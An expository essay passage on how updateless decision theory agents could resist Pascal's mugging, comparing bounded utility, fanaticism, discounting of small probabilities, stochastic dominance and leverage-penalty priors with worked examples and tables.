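One could build those diminishing returns into the weights by weighting each life according to the bits needed to describe its world plus the bits needed to find that life within it. Picking out one life among N takes about log₂ N bits, so a typical life gets about 1/N of its world's weight, and the lives share that weight however many there are. But this amounts to deciding that a typical life matters half as much when the population doubles. The total can still be infinite if a single life can be arbitrarily good, or if the agent counts paperclips and gives each one the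 full weight of its world.

The LessWrong contributor Squark set out a fuller theory in *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions*. Squark represents every possible universe as an infinite string of bits, weights the strings by the universal prior, and has a UDT agent maximise expected utility over all of them without updating. Squark's example is an agent that wants "gliders", small moving patterns in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. To care about gliders in any universe, the agent looks for regions it can read as a grid following those rules, and values the gliders it finds there. Squark assumes a bounded utility function to guarantee that the expectations converge, and so doesn't derive the bound from UDT either.

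The weights do affect how the agent values different times. What happens late in one universe also happens at the start of another, whose program starts at that point. A moment 3↑↑↑3 seconds after the beginning is easy to specify, so it gets much more weight than a random moment about as far in the future. Wei Dai saw no reason to care more about it. He suggested that the universal prior might only limit how much a finite being can care about each part of reality, without determining how much it should. Squark replied that one can treat only the product of weight and utility as meaningful, so changing the machine that defines the prior amounts to changing the utility function.

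If Squark is right, a UDT agent's low weight for the mugger's world and its limited concern for the people there are the same thing. It matters only that the sum of the products P(w) · U(w, π) is finite. UDT does not guarantee this, so the designer has to choose weights and values that make the sum finite.

Christiano defends diminishing returns as a description of what he actually values. He doesn't think a universe twice as large is generally twice as important, although within a given universe he considers twice as much flourishing nearly twice as good. If two equally simple universes had 10^20 and 10^30 people, he might care twice as much about events in the larger one, or only slightly more, but not 10^10 times as much. Even if he cared twice as much, each life in the larger universe would matter only one five-billionth as much as a life in the smaller one.

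Christiano also points out that copying a universe 10^10 times makes its description only slightly longer. Anyone who counts people in proportion to their number should therefore care mainly about universes copied 3↑↑↑3 times, and then has no stable way to compare decisions. In the discussion of *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, he argues that if utilities are large but bounded, keeping one's options open, learning more and staying sane is a reasonable way to seek even an enormous payoff. He says he cares less about each individual life if it happens in a big universe, which one reader found counterintuitive.

 

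### The price of a bound

Beckstead and Thomas use an example to show what an agent gives up by bounding utility. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth 10 years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by 10 and lowers the probability by only 0.1 per cent. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket is worth 10^50,000 years but has less than one chance in 10^21 of working.

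An agent that values years without limit takes every swap. An agent that uses the formula for U(n) above, with B at 10^12 years, stops early:

| Swaps | Years if the ticket works | Probability | Expected utility with the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 | 9.99 |
| 12 | 10^12 | 0.9881 | 4.94 × 10^11 |
| 15 | 10^15 | 0.9851 | 9.841 × 10^11 |
| 16 | 10^16 | 0.9841 | 9.840 × 10^11 |
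| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | About 2 × 10^−22 | About 2 × 10^−10 |

The agent refuses the sixteenth swap. It would still refuse if the devil offered 10^100 or 3↑↑↑↑3 years at that probability, because 10^15 years already give it more than 99.9 per cent of its maximum utility.

Beckstead and Thomas call a theory timid if it sometimes refuses to accept a slightly lower probability of a payoff, however much larger the payoff becomes. A reckless theory will give up any sure payoff for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough one. They prove that every theory is timid, reckless or non-transitive, meaning it can rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C. If a theory isn't timid, some increase in the payoff always makes up for a slight drop in probability. A finite series of slight drops leads from certainty to any positive probability, so a transitive theory must rank the last gamble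 above the original sure payoff. An agent that maximises expected utility is timid if its utility function is bounded above and reckless if it isn't.

Timidity affects small payoffs too, though it can look reasonable when the payoff at risk is enormous. Suppose a machine has a one in ten chance of being switched on, and will save 1,000 lives if it is. An engineer can make it save 10,000, but the new version has a 1 per cent failure rate and saves only 999 lives when it fails. Each further change multiplies the number of lives usually saved by 10 and reduces the number saved in a failure by one. Every change seems clearly worth making.

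With the same bounded function applied to lives, the agent accepts 23 changes and refuses the 24th. That change would save 10^27 lives instead of 10^26 with probability 0.099, but 976 instead of 977 with probability 0.001. The agent refuses it to protect one life, even though the much larger gain is 99 times as likely as the loss.

A bound on the total value of the world also makes choices depend on distant events. If remote galaxies already contain 10^15 happy lives, the agent is so near its limit that creating another million lives here is worth about one unit instead of a million. This is awkward for Dai's formulation of UDT, in which utility can depend on the whole history of a world, including parts the agent can't affect.

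Timidity doesn't stop an agent from favoring long shots either. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out a conspiracy theory that earlier generations hid a terrible past. If the past was good, utility is so near its upper limit that benefiting everyone alive adds, say, only a millionth of a unit. If the theory is true, helping a few people might add 10 units. The agent should then prefer a plan that helps only those few, and only if the theory is true, as long as it gives the theory a probability above about one in 10 million.

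Uncertainty about the bound creates a further problem. Beckstead and Thomas argue that if an agent handles uncertainty about values by maximising expected utility, any credence in a reckless theory makes it reckless. Suppose a designer is 99 per cent sure that utility has a limit of 10^12 and gives the remaining 1 per cent to its having no limit. If both theories are put on a common scale, that 1 per cent makes a 10^−20 chance of 10^30 units worth about 10^8 units, so an agent with the same uncertainty pays the mugger. To prevent this, the designer has to make the agent certain of the bound or find another way to combine theories of value.

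### The case for fanaticism

Some philosophers respond to these problems by accepting that an agent should prefer a tiny chance of a vast enough payoff to a modest sure one. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* calls this view fanaticism, which is nearly the same as recklessness. Wilkinson argues that an agent who rejects fanaticism must turn down attractive trade-offs like the devil's. The agent must also either treat pairs of gambles with the same structure inconsistently or be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability, and its rankings will depend on remote events, including some in ancient Egypt. Wilkinson adds that under many alternatives to fanaticism, the agent ranks gambles differently from how it knows it would rank them if it learned more.

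An agent that maximises the expectation of a bounded utility function avoids that last problem. If one gamble has the higher expected utility whatever the agent might learn, it also has the higher expected utility beforehand. But the dependence on ancient Egypt remains. *Egyptology and Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2023) defends this argument against objections from Russell and Goodsell. *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) likewise argues that the intuitions against fanaticism are untenable in full generality.

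Fanaticism also has serious problems. Beckstead and Thomas show, much as Christiano's results do, that reckless theories conflict with compelling dominance principles. They also show that these theories lead back to Pascal's original wager. For any tiny probability p, a reckless agent prefers a chance p of some finite payoff y to a given sure thing. An infinite payoff is better than y, so the agent also prefers a chance p of an infinite payoff to the sure thing. An agent that will pay any mugger who promises enough will therefore also give up any finite good for any chance, however small, of an infinite payoff such as heaven.

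Accepting fanaticism resolves Pascal's mugging for UDT only when the prior is narrow enough for expected utilities to exist. In that case, the agent should pay an isolated mugger who promises enough. Under the universal prior with unbounded utility, UDT still can't rank policies, even if it accepts fanaticism.

### Ignoring small probabilities

Monton proposes treating very small probabilities as zero before maximising expected utility. He calls this Nicolausian discounting, after Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested the idea in a letter of 1714. An agent with a threshold of one in 10 billion ignores Bostrom's mugger no matter how much he promises, and can still value lives in proportion to their number.

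Ignoring small probabilities can go wrong when every outcome is improbable. Suppose a free lottery has a trillion tickets, each with a different prize worth at least $1 million. Each prize has a one in a trillion chance, so the agent ignores them all and sees no value in a ticket that is certain to make it rich. The verdict also depends on how finely one describes the outcomes. "Ten years of happy life" may have a probability of one half, but each exact way those years could go has a tiny probability.

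Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, notes that agents who ignore improbable states also become indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a bad outcome and a far worse one if both have the same ignored probability. *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* adds that mixing several gambles can push an outcome's probability below the threshold for being ignored and reverse the agent's preference. Christiano finds ignoring small probabilities much less appealing than giving up unbounded utility.

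Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ignoring extreme payoffs instead of improbable ones. In their version, called tail discounting, a payoff is extreme if the chance of doing at least that well, or at least that badly, is below the threshold. The agent compares options by their expected value given that the payoff isn't extreme, and uses extreme payoffs only to break ties. This handles the lottery correctly, because nearly all its prizes aren't extreme. The agent also refuses the mugger, because the promised reward is extreme and the loss of $5 is not.

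But the exact threshold then matters far too much. A chance of creating 10^80 lives that falls just below the threshold is no better than a slightly larger chance, just above it, of creating one. The agent is also as exposed as before to claims above the threshold. If the threshold is 0.00001, a mugger whose claim has a probability of 0.000011 can still get any amount of money by promising enough. Cibinel (2023) argues in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* that any precise procedure for deciding which small probabilities to ignore leads either to similarly fanatical verdicts or to circular preferences. Letting the threshold vary with context doesn't solve the problem.

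### Where UDT could apply a cut-off

A broad prior gives every fully described world a tiny weight. If reproducing what an agent has seen takes a 1,000-bit program, the agent's own world has a weight of no more than about 10^−301. Ignoring individual worlds with a weight below one in 10 billion would discard that world along with the mugger's, and the agent would have no reason to step out of the way of a car. The cut-off therefore has to apply to something coarser than individual worlds.

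A rule of ignoring small probabilities could apply to events, such as the mugger's claim being true. But a UDT agent chooses its response to every possible observation in advance, and most detailed observations are also very improbable. For example, any particular sequence of 40 coin tosses has a prior probability of about 10^−12. An agent that ignored events with a probability below one in 10 billion would not care what it did after seeing any such sequence.

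Applying the cut-off to probabilities conditional on the observation would solve this, since the agent would consider only how likely the claim is now that it has heard it. However, this reintroduces updating. In counterfactual mugging, the heads world has a conditional probability of zero once the agent learns that the coin landed tails, so an agent with this cut-off would refuse to pay Omega.

Tail discounting looks more promising, because it keeps improbable worlds as long as their payoffs are ordinary. With a specified prior, it can work well. But under a universal prior, if the inhabited worlds have a total weight below the threshold and the rest are empty and worth zero, every nonzero payoff is extreme. All policies then tie on the normal payoffs, and the tie-breaker compares their expected values in the inhabited worlds. The mugger's promise dominates that comparison, just as it would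 without discounting.

### Stochastic dominance

Tarsney proposes a weaker rule than maximising expected utility. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching each level of payoff, and a better chance of reaching at least one. The rule forbids choosing a dominated option and permits everything else.

A rule that forbids only stochastically dominated options lets agents refuse favorable bets. For example, a bet with an even chance of winning 3 or losing 1 doesn't dominate refusing, because refusing guarantees at least 0 and the bet doesn't. An agent may therefore turn down the bet however often it is offered. But Tarsney points out that agents who care about the total value of the world are also uncertain how much value it contains apart from their choice. Adding this background value to the result of the bet can make taking the bet dominate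 refusing it.

This is because, for any total x, winning the bet brings the agent up to x if the background value is less than 3 units below x, while losing keeps the agent from reaching x if the background value is less than 1 unit above x. The bet therefore dominates if, for every x, the background value is at least as likely to be in the 3 units below x as in the 1 unit above. If the probability density halves with every 10 units of distance from the middle, the 3-unit interval contains more probability even in the lower tail, where the density is higher above x than below it, so the agent must take the bet. If the density halves with every unit, the condition fails and the agent may refuse.

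For a mugger who is honest with probability p, charges c and provides a net gain of V, the condition becomes

p · P ≥ (1 − p) · P, for every x.

The left side can't exceed p, however large V is. With p at 10^−20 and c at 5, the agent can be required to pay only if the background value is extremely unlikely to fall in any given 5-unit interval. If the density halves at regular distances, that distance must be at least about 3.5 × 10^20 units. With less background uncertainty, the agent is not required to pay, whatever the mugger promises. An updateless version of the rule gives the same result, because the probability of meeting the mugger multiplies both sides.

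By the same reasoning, an updateless agent should still pay Omega. Under its prior, a policy of paying has an even chance of gaining $10,000 or losing $100. If the density of the background value halves with every $1,000, that policy stochastically dominates refusing. Stochastic dominance can therefore distinguish the two muggings without bounding utility or ignoring small probabilities. However, an agent that uses this rule no longer follows UDT as defined, because the rule doesn't require it to choose the policy with the highest expected utility.

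This rule permits an agent to refuse Pascal's mugger but also permits it to pay. Its protection against the mugger weakens as the agent becomes less certain about the world. If the agent's uncertainty about background value is on the scale of Bostrom's 10^52 lives, a 10^−20 chance of a large enough payoff can make paying compulsory.

A universal prior also creates the opposite difficulty, because its uncertainty isn't smooth. Short programs concentrate weight on individual worlds with particular values. If one world where the mugger is lying has more weight than all the worlds where he is honest, paying lowers the chance of reaching that world's exact value by more than honest muggers can raise it. The agent may then refuse to pay, but similar concentrations of weight can also let it turn down Omega's offer and many ordinary good bets.

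## Priors that penalise large influence

The economist Robin Hanson suggested lowering the probability of the mugger's promise instead of bounding utility. In a comment on Yudkowsky's original post, he argued that a claim to give one person power over the fate of N others should have a prior probability of about 1/N, so that the probability falls as fast as the stakes rise. He gave a better reason for such probabilities than Hiller and Hasan's Pascal, who wanted them only because he wished to keep his wallet.

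### How rare influence must be

If one person decides the fate of N others, someone who doesn't yet know which of these people they are has about a 1/N chance of being the one who decides. One of Yudkowsky's readers compared this to the chance that aliens will land next year and pick you at random to rule Earth. To calculate that, you estimate the chance that such aliens will land and divide it by about 7 billion, which is an ordinary step in the calculation rather than a special penalty.

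In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky gives a more careful count that allows for shared responsibility. Suppose that at most 10 people's decisions settle any one event, and at most 10 such events settle any one person's fate. Each person's fate then depends on at most 100 decisions, so a population of M people has at most 100M links between someone who decides and someone affected. Anyone who decides the fate of N people accounts for N of these links, so at most 100M/N people can do this, and the chance of being one of them is at most 100/N. Yudkowsky calls this reduction in probability a leverage penalty.

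Suppose that a mugger's story takes k bits to describe and promises to save N lives. If we ignore the factor of 100 and apply the leverage penalty on top of the usual penalty for complexity, the story has a weight of 2^−k/N. The expected number of lives saved is then

(2^−k/N) × N = 2^−k,

which doesn't depend on N. As the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal’s Mugging* points out, the mugger can no longer improve the offer by naming a larger number. Gwern's *Notes on Pascal’s Mugging* likewise proposes a prior that falls in proportion to the promise, because it puts a limit on what the agent can lose.

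The complexity penalty is still necessary. In one of Yudkowsky's dialogues, an agent gives the claim a probability of exactly 1/N, and so expects to save one life for $5. It haggles and pays a penny to save a five-hundredth as many people. Such an agent also has no finite expected utility, because every possible N adds one expected life. With both penalties, a story of k bits adds only 2^−k expected lives, and these contributions sum to at most 1. De Blanc's theorem does not apply, because it requires some program to calculate a lower limit on every world's weight. Here the weight depends on how many people the world contains, and no program can put an upper limit on that for every world.

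### Pascal's Muggle

Yudkowsky's "Pascal's Muggle" describes a mugger who offers to save a googolplex lives for $5. An agent with a leverage penalty refuses because it puts the probability that he will do so at one in a googolplex. The mugger's clothes then turn into robes full of tiny galaxies, and a gap edged with blue fire opens in the sky. The agent now accepts that the mugger has magic powers, but it still refuses because it remains certain that he will not save a googolplex people.

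The agent is following its prior correctly. Raising a probability of one in a googolplex to something noticeable would take about a googol bits of evidence. Yudkowsky generously estimates that a lifetime of sensory experience could favour one hypothesis over another by at most 10^(10^26) to 1. The chance that the agent's neurons had randomly rearranged themselves and produced a false experience would always be greater than one in a googolplex. The agent also has to reject the physicist's equations that predict a googolplex descendants, even though they are simple and fit all the data.

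The penalty causes no such trouble with stakes on the scale of the visible universe. Suppose the galaxies within our reach could support 10^80 centuries of life, and that their future depends on the hundred billion humans who have lived so far. Yudkowsky puts the prior probability of being one of those humans at about 10^−68. Overcoming that prior takes about 226 bits of evidence, and looking around a room provides far more, since hardly anyone except an early human would see that room.

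Yudkowsky then noticed that the agent might pay after all. If the torn sky is a billion times likelier when the mugger is honest, the probability rises from 1/N to 10^9/N. Multiplied by N lives, this makes the offer worth a billion lives. The agent would value the offer equally if the mugger had named a far larger number, so it responds only to the strength of the evidence. (Yudkowsky leaves out the complexity penalty here. A story of 30 bits would bring the billion lives down to about one.)

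Yudkowsky found this reasoning "a bit suspicious", because the agent hands over $5 while remaining practically certain that it is doing no good. He said that if the sky opened, he would conclude that his prior had been wrong and start taking the mugger seriously. An agent with limited computing power can misjudge its own prior, just as a mathematician may give a theorem even odds until someone points out a lemma that makes it obvious. He would revise his prior only if he saw the sky open, and he refused to pay a mugger who merely asked him to imagine it.

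Mennen (2017), in *Against the Linear Utility Hypothesis and the Leverage Penalty*, objects that an agent can revise its probabilities just by imagining the evidence, as a mathematician can by thinking of the lemma. Suppose the agent considers today what it would believe if it saw the sky tear open. It gives that sight a probability of 10^−12, and decides that after seeing it, it would give the mugger a one in 1,000 chance of being honest. Its present probability that the mugger is honest must then be at least 10^−15, which is vastly larger than 1/3↑↑↑3.

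This objection is particularly hard for a UDT agent to avoid. The agent decides in advance, as part of its policy, how to respond if the sky tears open, so it can't put off thinking about the case until it happens.

### The penalty in a UDT agent's calculation

A UDT agent never raises the mugger's probability, but its choice can still depend on the evidence. Let T be the mugger's claim, with a weight of 2^−k/N, and let m now stand for everything the agent sees and hears, including any magic. Measure the price c in lives. A policy of paying on seeing m gains P(m and T) · N, which is P(m | T) · 2^−k, and costs P(m) · c. The agent therefore pays when

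P(m | T) / P(m) > c · 2^k.

The left side is how many times likelier the observation is if the claim is true. N does not appear.

Suppose that $5 spent elsewhere would save a thousandth of a life, and that an honest mugger would certainly produce the observation. The agent then needs the following evidence:

| Bits in the mugger's story | Likelihood ratio needed | Observation must have a prior probability below |
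|---|---|---|
| 20 | About 1,000 | 10^−3 |
| 40 | 1.1 × 10^9 | 9 × 10^−10 |
| 60 | 1.2 × 10^15 | 9 × 10^−16 |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 8 × 10^−28 |

If an agent has a one in 10,000 chance of hearing a bare claim from someone, the claim can provide a likelihood ratio of at most 10,000, so the agent refuses to pay when the mugger's story takes 40 bits to describe. If the agent sees the sky tear open, an event with a prior probability of 10^−12, the likelihood ratio can be as high as a trillion, and the agent pays for the same story. It pays whether the mugger promises to save a thousand lives or 3↑↑↑3.

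The possibility of hallucination limits this. If the agent has a 10^−12 chance of hallucinating the torn sky, no mugger can make that observation any less probable, so the agent remains a Muggle about stories longer than 49 bits and will not pay for them.

### Copies of the agent

Hanson's argument relies on the probability that you are the person with the influence. UDT doesn't assign probabilities to which person the agent is, so the 1/N factor needs a different justification.

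Mennen's post illustrates the difficulty with a world that contains 3↑↑↑3 copies of the agent. A being who runs the world as a simulation disguises itself as an ordinary human, approaches one copy, and will kill all the others if that copy refuses to pay $5. No other copy ever meets anyone like this. The description of the world already determines which copy meets the mugger, so the calculation does not include a 1 in 3↑↑↑3 chance of being that copy. An agent that reasons about which copy it is would treat being approached as overwhelming evidence against this world. A UDT agent does not reduce the world's weight, so it pays if it counts every life in full.

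A reader replied that the agent should also consider a world with as many copies but no honest mugger. Frauds approach a fixed share of the copies, so the total cost of paying them also grows with the number of copies. Mennen accepted this and considered still larger worlds in a follow-up, *More on the Linear Utility Hypothesis and the Leverage Prior*. Let N be 3↑↑↑3, and suppose a world with N² copies contains N honest muggers, each with power over N lives. Some illustrative weights show how the answer changes as the agent adds worlds to its calculation, assuming that frauds reach one copy in 10^10 and that $5 is again worth a thousandth of a life.

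| World added to the calculation | Weight | Largest expected gain so far, in lives | Largest expected cost so far, in lives | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N copies, one honest mugger | 10^−30 | 10^−30 × N | Negligible | Pay |
| N copies, only frauds | 10^−10 | 10^−30 × N | 10^−23 × N | Refuse |
| N² copies, N honest muggers | 10^−33 | 10^−33 × N² | 10^−23 × N | Pay |
| N² copies, only frauds | 10^−13 | 10^−33 × N² | 10^−26 × N² | Refuse |

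The answer keeps changing with N³ copies, N⁴ copies and so on. Mennen compares this to asking whether 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … adds up to 0 or 1. Comparing worlds of equal size favours refusing, as Hanson's penalty does, but nothing requires the agent to stop after such a comparison. Mennen therefore withdrew the earlier claim that UDT tells the agent to pay, and concluded that an agent that values lives in proportion to their number has no coherent preference here.

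### Dividing a world's weight among its people

A UDT agent can get the missing 1/N by dividing each world's weight among the people in it. This would make sense in a picture of reality that Yudkowsky suggests, where each possible world gets "magical reality fluid" according to the length of its program and divides it among all the events it contains. He chose a silly name because he felt confused about the idea. If a world has weight 2^−k and contains N people, each person then has weight 2^−k/N, and saving them all is worth 2^−k.

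In Mennen's series of worlds, the factors of N and N² drop out. Paying then has a total expected loss of about 10^−23 from the worlds with frauds and an expected gain of only about 10^−30 from those with honest muggers, so the agent refuses no matter how many larger worlds it considers.

Dividing the weight also changes how an agent bets. Suppose the world is equally likely to contain one person or two, and everyone in it may bet on which. Mennen points out that an agent that counts each person's winnings in full should risk up to $2 to win $1 on the two-person world, because two people collect if the bet wins. If the weight of the two-person world is divided between its people, each win counts half as much, and the agent should risk no more than $1.

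The two ways of betting match two standard rules for reasoning from one's own existence. Under the self-indication assumption, you favour worlds in proportion to how many people are in your position, which leads to the same bets as counting winnings in full. Under the self-sampling assumption, you treat yourself as a random member of whichever world is real, which leads to the same bets as dividing the weight. The self-sampling assumption can give the mugger's claim a probability of about 1/N, as Hanson's argument requires. An agent using UDT can bet according to either rule, so UDT itself does not imply the penalty.

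The shares don't have to be equal. In the scheme that counts the bits needed to find each life, which Wei Dai once proposed, a typical person gets about 1/N of the world's weight, but "the person who receives a genuine offer from the simulator" might take only 50 bits, however large N is. Whether this lets the mugger back in depends on what the agent does with the weights:

| How the agent treats a k-bit world with N people | Expected value of saving them |
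|---|---|
| Gives the world its full weight and counts every life in full | 2^−k × N |
| Gives itself a 1/N chance of being the decider and counts every life in full | 2^−k |
| Gives itself a 2^−50 chance of being the decider and counts every life in full | 2^−(k+50) × N |
| Divides the world's weight among the lives, equally or unequally | At most 2^−k |

The mugger can raise the first and third values without limit by naming a larger N. Dividing the weight among the people whose lives are at stake prevents this, no matter how unequal the shares are, as long as no single life can be arbitrarily good.

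Unequal shares also help with a test in Mennen's first post. After tearing open the sky, the mugger adds that if he is honest about the 3↑↑↑3 lives, some unrelated and unlikely claim X is also true. Most people would then be more willing to bet a little money on X, but an agent with a leverage penalty would not, because it still considers it practically impossible that the mugger is honest. Mennen concludes that the penalty isn't people's real reason for refusing the mugger, and that their utility is bounded.

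A UDT agent that divides weight equally also ignores the tip about X, because its own winnings in the mugger's world count for only 1/N of that world's weight. If it instead has a 50-bit address, it keeps 2^−50 of the weight and can profit from the tip. The lives at stake then have at most 2^50 (about 10^15) times the agent's own weight. If the agent gives the mugger a 10^−20 chance of being honest, the offer is worth at most about 10^−5 lives, and the agent keeps its $5. If the torn sky raised that chance to one in a million, the agent would pay, but it would no longer be practically certain that paying did no good.

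The drawback is that the agent cares more about people who are easy to locate. Mennen doubts that this could be right unless there is more of an experience in one place than in another, and sees no strong reason to think there is. A reader replied that a division of weight can be natural without being physically real, and that without one we might have to care about minds that could be read into a city's traffic lights using an elaborate enough code. Mennen granted this, but pointed out that the universe might be infinite and much the same everywhere, in which case no finite description could pick out any location.

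### Payoffs that are not made of people

Hanson's original argument works only if the mugger's promise involves people who could have been in the agent's place. In the comments on Yudkowsky's 2007 post, Michael Vassar suggested a mugger who threatens to create a vast number of pigs in a factory farm. If pigs don't count among those who might have faced the mugger, facing him is no longer a one-in-N coincidence. Yudkowsky admitted he was stumped. Another reader imagined a madman who threatens to keep you alive, tied up in a spaceship, for 3↑↑↑3 years. Only one life is at stake, so counting people gives almost no penalty.

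To fix this, Yudkowsky counts events instead of people. A life of N years contains at least N events, so a randomly chosen event has at most about a 100/N chance of being the one that determines all the others. Counting events also works for pigs, but not for a single moment of pleasure 3↑↑↑3 times as intense as usual, unless that moment consists of correspondingly many events.

A reader proposed a further case to test what the agent may infer from its own experience. In a possible world, immensely powerful computers simulate N happy beings, who all see a floating sign telling them they are in a simulation. Almost everyone in this world sees a sign, but you don't, so you can be sure that if the world is real, you are one of the few who might influence it. Yudkowsky at first accepted this enormous update. The reader replied that almost any action would then have an enormous expected value,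 because the probability of such worlds is low but greater than 1/N. Yudkowsky agreed that this sounded like a problem.

One response is to treat the missing sign as evidence against the whole world, since you are N times likelier to see no sign in an ordinary world. That restores the penalty, but it resembles the doomsday argument, which holds that humanity probably has no vast future because we would be unlikely to find ourselves so early in it. A UDT agent that divides weight doesn't need this inference. The simulated beings share their world's weight whatever they see, so together they can't count for more than 2^−k.

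Dividing weight also covers cases where the agent isn't in the affected world. A predictor in a world without muggers might create N lives if it predicts that the agent would pay a mugger. Hanson's argument doesn't obviously apply here, since nobody in that world is in the agent's position, but the N lives still have to share the world's weight. This limits what the predictor can offer, but not the influence it gets from having a short program, which was the difficulty with Lizard World.

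The equal version also has a problem in less exotic cases. If two worlds have equally long programs, and one will contain 10^80 lives while the other will contain 10^11, the agent cares no more about saving everyone in the first than about saving everyone in the second. Someone who thinks a vast future makes human survival more important should find this hard to accept.

### Choosing a prior for its consequences

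Philosophers often call it dogmatic to give large influence a tiny prior probability. They argue that an agent should form its beliefs before using them to make decisions. An agent that lowers a probability because it dislikes the result of the expected utility calculation seems guilty of wishful thinking.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, tried to answer this complaint by deriving the prior from experience. Suppose you have learned from experience that the values of your actions follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The chance that an action is worth more than 10 units is then about 10^−23, and the chance that it is worth more than 100 is below 10^−2,000. These probabilities fall much faster than the promised payoff grows, so you can refuse the mugger. Karnofsky also allows a log-normal distribution, which falls more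 slowly but still faster than 1/N once the stakes are large.

Everyday choices seem a poor guide to whether a stranger has powers from another universe. A bell curve also makes the agent resist evidence more than Hanson's penalty does, which worsens the Pascal's Muggle problem. Under Hanson's penalty, evidence that is a billion times more likely if the mugger is honest than if he is lying makes the expected value of his offer about a billion times higher, whatever he promises. Under the bell curve, the same evidence makes almost no difference if he promises enough.

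Experience helps a UDT agent even less, because it chooses its policy using the prior it had before any experience. An uneventful past is part of what it observes, and many worlds with an honest mugger contain exactly the same past. Karnofsky's curve would have to be part of the original prior, so life experience couldn't justify it.

Another defence of the penalty is an analogy with Occam's razor. If every sequence of 100 coin tosses is equally likely, 99 heads in a row are no evidence about the next toss. Learning requires a prior that favours some patterns over others, and we can't justify that preference by experience without arguing in a circle. We adopt it because we couldn't learn otherwise. Similarly, the argument goes, an agent with unbounded utility can't compare its options unless its prior penalises large influence, so it should adopt such a prior and hope that the world matches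 it.

This defends having some prior that makes the sums converge, but it doesn't single out 1/N or show that the agent should keep utility unbounded. The defence is also less convincing for priors that give infinite stakes a probability of exactly zero. A critic objects that an agent with such a prior would remain certain that it could never affect an infinite amount of happiness, even after waking up in heaven and living there for thousands of years. A defender of the penalty answers that probabilities only describe how an agent will choose, so assigning zero doesn't mean feeling certain.

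That answer suits a UDT agent if, as Squark suggested, only the product of weight and utility is meaningful. Dividing a world's weight among its people can then express how much the agent cares about each person rather than what it believes about the world, so the charge of wishful thinking no longer applies. But the agent's designer has to defend the division as a value and explain why a person's death should matter less because the world contains more people.
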